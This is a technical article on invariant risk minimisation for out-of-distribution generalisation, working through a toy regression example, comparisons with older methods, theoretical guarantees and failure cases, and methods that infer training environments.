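# Invariant risk minimisation and its adversarial formulations

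## What invariant risk minimisation tries to learn

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains machine-learning models on data from several sources so that the models rely only on patterns common to all of those sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a remedy for a common failure, in which a model does well on data that resemble its training data but badly once circumstances change. Good performance on data from environments absent from training is called out-of-distribution generalisation. The IRM problem is hard to solve, and later researchers have recast it as a game between the data sources and as training against an explicit opponent.

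The usual example is a program that distinguishes cows from camels. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels stand in desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. This difference suggests that the link between cows and grass may not hold elsewhere. Practitioners usually shuffle all their data together before training, which hides the difference.

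Each country in this example is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection. Each environment $e$ has its own probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in an environment is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled data. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments.

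With these terms Arjovsky and colleagues can state what they are after. There is a small set of training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and a much larger set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, which contains the training environments and every other condition, real or hypothetical, that the model might meet. The aim is a predictor with a low value of

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f).$$

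Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, considers averaging over the possible test environments instead of taking the worst case. Averaging would make sense if anyone could say how probable each environment is, but that knowledge seldom comes in the form of a probability distribution, and the resulting integrals are often intractable. Using the worst case also has a drawback, because a single very noisy environment can determine the maximum, and two predictors that differ only in the easy environments then score the same.

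The cow example is also a relatively mild case. With unlimited photographs, ordinary training would learn to rely on shape, because shape identifies a cow every time and grass does so only 80 or 90% of the time. Arjovsky points out that the problem comes from limited data and large networks, which tend to pick up whichever cue is easier. The problem is harder when the spurious feature is the better predictor in every training environment, because more data of the same kind would not help.

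### Example 1

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small regression problem of this harder kind:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0,1).$$

The arrows are assignments, as in a computer program. The first line draws $X_1$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Then $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, which is like a fairly accurate measurement of $Y$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

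Least-squares regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regression on $X_2$ alone gives a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$. Regression on both features combines two estimates of $Y$, $X_1$ with error variance $\sigma^2$ and $X_2$ with error variance 1. It weights each in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, so the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$.

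| Features in the regression | Coefficients, $\sigma^2=10$ | Mean squared error | Coefficients, $\sigma^2=20$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient across environments, but it is by far the least accurate of the three. Selecting by training error would favour the regression on both features, whose error is 11 times smaller than that of the regression on $X_1$ in the first environment and 21 times smaller in the second.

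That choice is bad because $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and every noise level in $Y$ up to some finite maximum. An environment can fix $X_2$ at any value, such as a million, so a linear rule that puts any weight on $X_2$ can have an arbitrarily large error. The same is true of a rule whose coefficient on $X_1$ is not 1, since $X_1$ may also take any distribution. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is therefore the only linear predictor with a finite worst-case risk.

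### Four older approaches that miss the rule

The rule looks easy to find, since two columns of a table are enough to point it out. Yet the standard methods of 2019 all missed it. For a linear rule $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ the risk in Example 1 works out as

$$R^e = \sigma^2\left[(1-a_1-a_2)^2 + (1-a_2)^2\right] + a_2^2,$$

and most of what goes wrong follows from this formula.

ERM averages the risk over the two environments. If they supply equal amounts of data, this replaces $\sigma^2$ with 15 and gives a weight of 1/16 on $X_1$ and 15/16 on $X_2$. The resulting rule has an error below 1 in training. In a new environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ where the effect has changed sign, so that $X_2$ equals $-Y$ plus noise, its error is about 74, compared with 10 for the invariant rule and 20 for a predictor that always answers zero. Arjovsky grants that ERM is essentially the best choice when future environments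 come from the same random process as the training environments, average performance is what counts, and nothing else is known about the data. Example 1 is different because the training environments both have large $\sigma^2$, the test environments can be almost anything, and a good deal is known about the structure.

Robust optimisation does not find the invariant rule in Example 1, although it seems closer to that aim because it minimises the risk in the worst training environment. It usually subtracts a baseline $r_e$ from each risk first, to keep noisy environments from dominating. Without baselines, the environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ has at least as high a risk as the other under any rule, so the method returns that environment's own regression, with a weight of 0.95 on $X_2$. With the variance of $Y$ as the baseline, which is a common choice, the other environment determines the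 solution and the weight is 0.91. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that no other baseline would help. Under standard regularity conditions, the solution of the robust problem is also a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training risks, with non-negative weights. In Example 1 any such weighting amounts to replacing $\sigma^2$ by some number between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ always stays between 0.91 and 0.95, a range that excludes the invariant rule.

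Domain adaptation methods instead look for features whose distribution is the same in every environment, sometimes using an adversary, and then train a predictor on those features. In Example 1, the variance of a feature $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ is $\sigma^2[(a_1+a_2)^2 + a_2^2] + a_2^2$, which is equal in the two environments only if both coefficients are zero. Matching the distributions therefore discards $X_1$ along with everything else. Matching does work on a version of the example in the thesis, where $X_1$ has a fixed distribution and only the strength of the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ varies, but it fails if the mean of $X_1$ also shifts.

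A predictor needs a feature to relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The underlying mistake is to require instead that the feature be equally common in each. Arjovsky and colleagues give a classification example in which half of the labels are positive in one environment and 90% in the other, and nothing else differs. Matched features force the classifier to predict the same share of positives in both, so if it classifies the first environment perfectly, it must be wrong on at least 40% of the second. (The paper says accuracy there can be at most 20%, but the proportions it gives allow 60%.) A classifier trained on the first environment alone would have done better.

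The closest predecessor of IRM is invariant causal prediction. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assume that $Y$ is a linear function of some subset of the input variables plus noise that is independent of those variables, and that the coefficients and the noise distribution are the same in every environment. Their procedure tests this hypothesis for every subset and keeps the variables common to all the subsets it does not reject. If the tests have an error rate of at most $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every variable it returns belongs to the true subset. It may miss some variables in that subset, and with only one environment it returns none, because the empty set then passes the test.

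The assumption itself fails on Example 1. The residuals from the regression on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and no other subset satisfies the hypothesis either, so with plenty of data the procedure rejects every subset. With less data, a test that compares variances could do worse by rejecting the correct set, $X_1$, while accepting $X_2$ alone, whose residual variances of 0.95 and 0.98 are nearly equal.

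The method succeeds if the noise in $Y$ keeps a variance of 10 and only the variance of $X_1$ changes, from 10 to 20. $X_1$ then passes on its own, as does the pair of $X_1$ and $X_2$, whose weights are 1/11 and 10/11 in both environments. The empty set and $X_2$ alone fail. The variable common to the two passing subsets is $X_1$, which is the right answer. The method therefore failed in the original example because the noise in $Y$ changed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains more generally that any method which infers causes from equal risks needs the causal predictor's risk to be constant, whereas a method that compares conditional means does not.

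Invariant causal prediction is also hard to scale, because with $d$ variables there are $2^d$ subsets to test. Screening the variables beforehand reduces the burden, but *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) cites a proof that solving for exact invariance is NP-hard, which means no fast general algorithm is known. The search would make little sense for photographs even if it were fast. A cow can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label.

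### The invariant predictor

IRM therefore drops two requirements of the older method. It learns features computed from the inputs instead of selecting a subset of them, and it requires only that the best prediction from those features stay the same, even if the noise around that prediction changes.

The model has two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ predicts the label from the features. (Researchers say "classifier" even when the label is a number.) The combination $w \circ \Phi$ is an invariant predictor across a set of environments if $w$ is the best possible classifier on top of $\Phi$ in every one of them at once:

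$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e.$$

For squared loss this condition has a plain statistical meaning. Among all the cases with the same feature value $h$, the single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, works the same way, with the probability of each label in place of the average. One classifier can be optimal in two environments, then, exactly when

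$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. In Example 1 the average of $Y$ given $X_1 = h$ is $h$ in both environments, although the spread around it doubles in variance. Given $X_2 = h$ it is $0.95h$ in one and $0.98h$ in the other. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, describe equality of conditional expectations as the minimal assumption that invariant-learning methods share; some methods demand that the whole conditional distribution of the label agree. For yes-or-no labels the two demands coincide, because the average determines the distribution.

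Whether a feature counts as invariant can depend on the loss. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give a counterexample with 0–1 loss, which counts only whether the answer is right or wrong. A cause $X_1$ predicts a binary $Y$ with 75% accuracy in every environment. An effect $X_2$ is a copy of $Y$ with 10%, 20% and 30% of its values flipped in the three training environments. Predicting that $Y$ equals $X_2$ is the best use of $X_2$ in all three, so $X_2$ qualifies as invariant under 0–1 loss even though its reliability changes. In a fourth environment that flips 80% of the values, the accuracy of this prediction falls to 20%. Under squared loss or cross-entropy, the best predictor based on $X_2$ would differ between the training environments, because it depends on the probability of each answer and not only on which answer is more likely.

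Invariance alone is not enough, because a representation that maps every input to zero can pass the test and predicts nothing useful. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore ask for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

$$\min_{(\Phi,w)\in\mathcal{I}}\;\left[R^1(w\circ\Phi)+\dots+R^n(w\circ\Phi)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of training environments and the constraint set $\mathcal{I}$ contains every pair $(\Phi,w)$ that forms an invariant predictor across them.

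Invariant risk minimisation chooses the features $\Phi$ and the classifier that give the lowest total training risk, among pairs for which no other classifier on the same features would have lower risk in any environment. The problem has two levels because checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is admissible requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment, and every change to $\Phi$ changes all of these inner problems. Practical versions such as IRMv1 therefore replace the constraint with a penalty.

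Example 1 is small enough to solve by hand, at least for linear representations. Take a single feature $\Phi = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$. The best multiplier for it in an environment is the covariance of $\Phi$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $\Phi$:

$$w^e = \frac{a_1 + 2a_2}{(a_1+a_2)^2 + a_2^2 + a_2^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The noise level enters only through the last term of the denominator. So $w^e$ is the same at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $a_2$ is zero, which makes the prediction $X_1$, or the numerator is zero, which makes the prediction always 0. A representation that keeps both features separately fails, because its best classifiers are the two different regressions in the last row of the table. Only two linear predictors therefore meet the constraint, and IRM picks $X_1$ because its total risk is $10+20=30$, compared with $20+40=60$ for the constant.

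This problem refers only to the training environments, but Arjovsky proves a bound that connects it to the worst-case risk over $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$. Suppose the loss never exceeds $C$, the expected loss in training is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}}$ at every feature value, and the label's distribution given the features differs by at most $\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$ between any two environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$. Then the risk in every environment is at most $\delta_{\mathrm{ERR}} + C\,\delta_{\mathrm{INV}}$. The last assumption is the most demanding because it includes environments that nobody has observed. Whether invariance in training extends to them depends on the number of training environments and how they differ.

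### Invariance and causation

The feature in Example 1 is invariant because it is the cause of $Y$. The example's three assignments form a structural equation model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes, or parents, plus independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for instance by fixing $X_2$ at zero, and every intervention creates a new environment. If the equation for $Y$ stays the same, $Y$ depends on its parents in the same way however much the rest of the system changes. Peters and colleagues built their method on this property. They also warn that it holds for the complete set of direct causes, but may not hold for indirect causes or for only some of the direct ones.

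Arjovsky and colleagues allow a slightly larger set, $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, which contains every intervention that creates no causal loops, leaves the average of $Y$ given its parents unchanged, and keeps the variance of $Y$ given its parents within a finite range. Noise levels may therefore vary, as they do in Example 1. They state that, over this set, a predictor is invariant if and only if it has the best possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of $Y$ alone. This excludes even the constant predictor, which was invariant across the two training environments because $Y$ averages zero in both, but is no longer invariant when an intervention moves the mean of $X_1$.

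*Invariant Risk Minimization* treats invariance as a more basic notion than causation. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, holds under many conditions, yet it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which. The pixels of a photograph have no sensible causal graph either. In both cases, one can still test on data whether a prediction is stable across environments. The causal view also suggests where IRM may help. When people label pictures, the label is an effect of the picture, so the relation is already fairly stable and ERM may do well. IRM may have more to offer when an X-ray image is labelled with a biopsy result, because the person labelling did not derive the result from the image.

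The equivalence is limited because, as Arjovsky explains, other predictors are also invariant unless $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains all possible interventions that leave $Y$ alone. In the repaired version of Example 1, for example, if environments can differ only in the distribution of $X_1$, the regression on both features is also invariant. Its error is 0.91, compared with 10 for the causal rule, so insisting on the causal rule would waste useful information. The inference from invariance back to causes is therefore weak, and *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) cautiously states that the true parents must be invariant and that an invariant set is a natural candidate for the parents.

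Kühne and colleagues formalise this observation by defining a "stable blanket", which consists of the parents of $Y$, those effects of $Y$ that no intervention can reach directly or through another effect, and the other causes of those effects. Given the causal graph, prediction from the stable blanket is at least as accurate as prediction from the parents in every environment the interventions can produce. In their simulations with linear equations, the error of both predictors stays constant as the interventions grow stronger, and it is lower for the stable blanket. The error of a predictor that uses all the variables rises steeply.

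A predictor based on the causes of $Y$ can also fail to be invariant if some causes are missing from the data. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) explains why. The mechanism that produces $Y$ from all its parents may be stable, but a predictor that has only the observed parents must average over the unobserved ones, and the relation between observed and unobserved parents can change across environments. Suppose part of the noise in Example 1 were an unmeasured cause, correlated with $X_1$ in one environment but not in the other. The coefficient on $X_1$ would then change too, and there would be no useful invariant rule to find.

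A predictor can be invariant in every training environment without using any cause of the target $Y$, which is a problem for IRM. Kühne and colleagues construct an example with squared loss, in which $Y$ is noise with variance 1. The feature $X_1$ equals $Y$ plus noise and a shift $\delta$ that depends on the environment, and $X_2$ equals the same shift plus separate noise. Subtracting $X_2$ from $X_1$ cancels the shift, so the rule $(X_1 - X_2)/3$ is invariant however many values of $\delta$ the training data include. Its risk is 2/3, compared with 1 for a constant prediction. An intervention that replaces $X_1$ with unrelated noise but leaves $X_2$ unchanged raises the risk to $1 + (2+\delta^2)/9$, which grows without limit as the shift grows. IRM would accept the rule because the two features shifted together in all the training environments.

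## Choosing the training environments

An invariance-based method can reject a feature, such as the difference $X_1-X_2$ in the example of Kühne and colleagues, only if the feature's relation to the label changes somewhere in the training data. It can keep a feature only if dividing the data into environments leaves that relation intact. Arjovsky therefore requires that some invariance exist across $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ and that the training environments cover the possible changes. To do so, there must be enough environments, they must differ enough, and they must themselves respect the invariance.

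### Splits that help and splits that harm

Splitting a dataset at random does not create distinct environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because both parts follow the same distribution. If the two environments of Example 1 were pooled, shuffled and cut in half, regression on both features would give the same weights in each half, apart from sampling error. The ERM solution would then appear invariant, and IRM would choose it because it is more accurate than a predictor that uses $X_1$ alone.

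Dividing the data by the value of some variable can create differences between environments that lead the invariance test to favour the wrong predictor. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 10$ throughout Example 1, and the cases with positive $X_2$ form one environment and those with negative $X_2$ the other. Because $X_2$ is a consequence of $Y$, this split sorts cases partly by the noise in $Y$. Among cases with $X_1 = 0$, the average of $Y$ is 0 before the split, but about 2.4 in the first environment and −2.4 in the second. The right predictor, which uses only $X_1$, therefore fails the test. The regression on both features is the wrong predictor, but it passes because the sign of $X_2$ adds nothing to a prediction that already uses $X_2$.

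Splitting on $X_1$, the cause, does less damage but does not help either. The average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is the same in both parts, as is the average of $Y$ given both features. No split that depends only on the model's inputs can change the best prediction from all of those inputs. Useful environments therefore need information from outside the inputs, such as the hospital or year the data came from.

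Which relation should stay fixed across environments depends on the causal structure of the data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three structures, each with its own condition. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the features should be independent of the environment given the label. In one kind of confounded data, the label should be independent of the environment given the features, which is a stricter form of IRM's condition. In another kind, the features should have the same distribution in every environment. Enforcing the first condition on data with the second structure removes the signal that predicts the label. The proposed method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and shifts weight towards the one that an accurate representation can satisfy. To distinguish the three structures,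 it needs environments that differ in the distribution of the inputs, of the inputs given the label, and of the label given the inputs. A handful of datasets may not differ in all three ways. On Colored MNIST, a set of digit images with misleading colours, the method still outperforms methods that use a fixed condition.

### How many environments it takes

Arjovsky and colleagues give a guarantee for linear models. They assume that $Y = Z_1\cdot\gamma + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the hidden features $Z_1$. The $d$ observed inputs $X$ are a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other features $Z_2$, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. A linear map can recover $Z_1$ from $X$. Let $r$ be the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. The training environments lie in "linear general position" of degree $r$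 if

$$|\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}| > d - r + \frac{d}{r} \quad\text{and}\quad \dim \operatorname{span}\left\{\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e\epsilon^e]\right\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} > d-r \;\text{ for every } x \neq 0.$$

When they do, a representation of rank $r$ that yields an invariant predictor in training also yields one across $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$.

The second condition is easier to read if $x$ stands for the difference between the learned coefficients and the right ones. Each environment then contributes one vector, and invariance requires the representation to map all of these vectors to zero. A representation of rank $r$ can map at most $d-r$ dimensions to zero. If the vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions for every non-zero $x$, invariance can hold only when $x$ is zero, which means the learned coefficients are the right ones.

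With two inputs and a single feature, $d=2$ and $r=1$, the count is $2-1+2=3$, so the guarantee requires at least four environments. With ten inputs, it requires at least 20 environments for one feature but eight for five features, because a representation that discards less leaves fewer ways for an error to go undetected.

Example 1 has only two environments, but IRM still finds the right rule. Adding environments with other noise levels would not make the guarantee apply. At $x = (-1, 0)$, the error of a predictor that always outputs zero, each environment contributes the vector $-\sigma^2(1,2)$, so the vectors all lie on one line whatever the noise levels. The condition therefore fails, but this does no harm because IRM rejects the constant predictor anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such coincidences have measure zero among possible sets of covariances. They also call the number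 of environments they require pessimistic, because two were often enough in their experiments.

Arjovsky extends the counting argument to nonlinear models. If a family of models has $q$ parameters and $p$ features, and contains the invariant predictor, the number of environments must be at least $q/p$. A network with a million parameters and 100 features would need at least 10,000 environments. Arjovsky treats this result as mostly illustrative because he has no proof that environments usually satisfy the nonlinear version of general position.

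Some problems need far fewer environments. Arjovsky also proves that two can be enough, however complex the representation, for a family of problems with a discrete cause $H$ and a binary effect $Z$:

$$Y \leftarrow \Psi(H) \oplus \epsilon_Y, \qquad Z \leftarrow Y \oplus \epsilon_Z^e, \qquad X = F(H,Z).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ flips a binary value when the noise equals 1. The label is a function of the cause, flipped at the same rate in every environment, while $Z$ is a copy of the label flipped at a rate that depends on the environment. The model's only input is $X$, an unknown but invertible mixture of the cause and $Z$. For all pairs of flip rates except a set of measure zero, any representation that is invariant across both environments must discard $Z$, and the most accurate one recovers $H$ exactly.

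To see why, suppose that both labels are equally common and that a representation keeps only $Z$. With flip rates of 10% and 20%, a case with $Z=1$ has the label 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. The proof extends this calculation to a general representation and shows that a mismatch remains unless the representation ignores $Z$ or the flip rates coincide in some special way. The proof uses the full average of the label given the features. A penalty that only compares linear classifiers is a weaker test, so it may need more environments. The proof also requires noise in the label. If $H$ determined $Y$ exactly, the label would not depend on $Z$ once $H$ was given, and a representation that kept both would still be invariant.

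### The threshold of Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses a simple model of classification to analyse what happens when there are too few environments, which neither of these results covers. A label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features are also Gaussian given the label, but their mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ change with the environment. The classifier's input is an injective function of all the features, so no information is lost.

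If that function is linear and the number of environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$, then, barring degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the environmental features. If instead $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has lower risk than the best predictor from the invariant features alone. An exact solution to the IRM problem then relies on environmental features, which IRM is meant to exclude.

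For example, suppose two environmental features have variance 1 and means equal to $(1,3)$ times the label in one environment and $(3,1)$ times the label in the other. Each feature is unstable, but their sum has mean $4y$ and variance 2 in both environments. Its best coefficient, twice the mean divided by the variance, is therefore 4 in both, so IRM does not rule it out. A third environment with means $(1,1)$ would lower the coefficient to 2, showing that the sum is unstable too. In general, each environment imposes one linear equation on the $d_e$ weights of such a combination, so a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than weights.

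The combination can also be much more accurate than the invariant features. Suppose the labels are balanced and the single invariant feature has mean $y$ and variance 1. A classifier that uses only this feature misclassifies 16% of cases, while one that uses only the sum misclassifies 0.2%. If a new environment reversed the means to $(-1,-3)$, the second classifier would misclassify 99.8% of cases.

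With one invariant and one environmental feature, the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues is two environments, whereas the count of Arjovsky and colleagues gives four. The lower number fits both Example 1 and the two-environment theorem, each of which has a single spurious variable. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the older theorem does not connect the rank of the representation to the objective that IRM minimises, and that for images it would require a number of environments proportional to the number of pixels. Their own threshold is lower, but they expect complex data to have far more environmental features than there are environments available.

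### Why more flexible models can evade the constraint

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that casts doubt on whether having enough environments also solves the nonlinear case. They place one ball around each training mean $\mu_e$ and another around its mirror image $-\mu_e$, making them large enough to hold nearly all the environmental features from that environment. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. The classifier applied to this representation is the one ERM would have chosen for all the features.

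On the training data this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. When all the variances equal 1, the proportion of training cases outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\left\{-d_e \min(\epsilon-1, (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\right\},$$

where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and $\epsilon = 2$, that is about four cases in a million. The invariance penalty is the squared gradient of the risk, so it shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$, up to a factor that grows with the dimension and the size of the means. The gain in accuracy from using all the features outside the balls shrinks only in proportion to $p_\epsilon$. In high dimensions the false predictor can therefore score better than the invariant one, even under a heavy penalty.

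In a new environment whose mean lies far enough from all the balls, nearly every case falls outside them, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the new mean also points strongly enough in the opposite direction to the training means, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. This bound assumes that the ERM classifier is reasonably good in each training environment, which is when people would want IRM.

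The construction works because the constraint is averaged over training data, so it does not limit a flexible representation where there are no data. Arjovsky's family of problems has no such gap, because the effect $Z$ has only two values and both occur in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume Gaussian features in many dimensions, a representation that can take any shape, and a penalty that tolerates small violations. Under these assumptions, they prove that there is a bad solution that scores well. The theorem does not establish whether training would find a function that switches so abruptly between regions.

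Nonlinear models can be given a guarantee under stronger assumptions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that the hidden variables, given the label and the environment, follow a distribution from a general exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. They also assume that the process that turns hidden variables into inputs is the same in every environment, and that no unobserved variable confounds the system. Under these conditions they can recover the hidden variables up to simple transformations, work out which of them cause the label, and train a classifier on those alone. This is consistent with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the procedure fits a model of how the data arose instead of solving the IRM problem.

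### How much data IRM needs

These results mostly suppose unlimited data from each environment. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, ask how many examples IRM needs compared with ERM, and find that the answer depends on the kind of shift. They first consider covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the average label given all the inputs does not. Both methods then converge on the same ideal predictor. Let $L$ bound the loss, $\nu$ be the acceptable excess risk, $\delta$ the acceptable probability of failure and $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of candidate models. ERM needs

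$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples. For a large set of candidates, IRM needs the same number with 4 in place of 2. With a million candidates, $L=1$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that comes to about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM.

When the inputs include an effect of the label, or a variable that shares a hidden cause with the label, ERM converges on the wrong predictor, and more data does not correct the error. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear and polynomial models trained on diverse environments, IRM comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right coefficients with a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the slack allowed in the invariance constraint. For polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of environments must grow as $n^p$, which soon becomes impractical.

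They tested the prediction on four versions of Colored MNIST with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. Neither method was clearly better under covariate shift, but IRM had the lower error in the other three versions. When a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM still made errors on 45% of test cases, compared with 70% for ERM and the 50% expected from guessing.

### When invariance does not single out the right features

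There are also problems that no number of environments can solve. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with two binary features. The label always equals $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$, and $X_{\mathrm{spu}}$ is a copy of $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$ with some values flipped, at a rate that varies with the environment. A linear classifier answers 1 when

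$$w_{\mathrm{inv}}X_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{spu}}X_{\mathrm{spu}} \ge \tfrac12(w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{spu}}).$$

Every such classifier with $w_{\mathrm{inv}} > |w_{\mathrm{spu}}|$ makes no errors in any training environment. Under 0–1 loss, each is therefore optimal in all of them, which makes it invariant, even if there are infinitely many training environments. But not all of these classifiers generalise. For example, if $w_{\mathrm{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\mathrm{spu}} = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. In a new environment where $X_{\mathrm{spu}} = 2$ and $X_{\mathrm{inv}} = 0$, the score is 1, which is above the threshold, so the prediction is wrong.

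The problem arises because the invariant feature is fully informative, meaning that the other inputs add nothing about the label once it is known. Ahuja and colleagues expect this to hold for most datasets that people label by looking at the inputs. In Example 1, the invariant feature is only partially informative, and $X_2$ carries extra information about $Y$, which makes the changing relation between them visible. Classification also has a limit that linear regression lacks. If a clear gap separates the two classes in training, and the invariant features can take values outside their training range, no algorithm can guarantee the right answer, since many boundaries separate the training classes equally well.

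Where the invariant features do stay within their range, Ahuja and colleagues add a second criterion, the information bottleneck. Among sufficiently accurate invariant predictors, it selects the one whose output has the least entropy. In the two-feature example with a flip rate of 10%, a representation that keeps both features has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, while one that keeps only $X_{\mathrm{inv}}$ has 1 bit and loses no accuracy. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output, which is easier to compute than its entropy.

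Compression cannot replace invariance, though. If the label depends on two independent causes, and a single effect predicts it better than both, the bottleneck alone would favour the effect. The combination was also unreliable in experiments. On a synthetic classification problem with fully informative features and three environments, IRM had an error of 45% and IRM with the bottleneck had none. With six environments, the combined method's error rose to 43%, while ERM with the bottleneck stayed at 2%. Ahuja and colleagues suggest tuning the two penalties better where the combined method performs worse.

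### Inferring environments that nobody recorded

Many datasets are a single pool, with no record of where each example came from. One response is to split the data into environments that expose a model's shortcuts. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) start with a reference model, usually trained by ERM. They hold it fixed and adjust each example's probability of belonging to one environment or the other to maximise the violation of invariance. Then they fix the partition and train a new model on it with IRM or a similar method.

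If the reference model relies only on a spurious feature, one partition with the largest violation of invariance puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most birds appear against their typical habitat, the search produced one environment of mostly matching backgrounds and one of mostly mismatched backgrounds. Accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose by 18% relative to ERM. On Colored MNIST, the inferred environments worked better than the original ones because the relationship between colour and label differs more between them.

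In *Adversarial Invariant Learning*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2021) use a min-max procedure that repeatedly constructs the most difficult partition for the model to learn from. They report strong results on Colored MNIST and on a sentiment dataset with misleading punctuation. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating between updating the model and updating the partition but found no benefit. They also saw a conceptual difficulty in ensuring that the final model is invariant across every partition found along the way.

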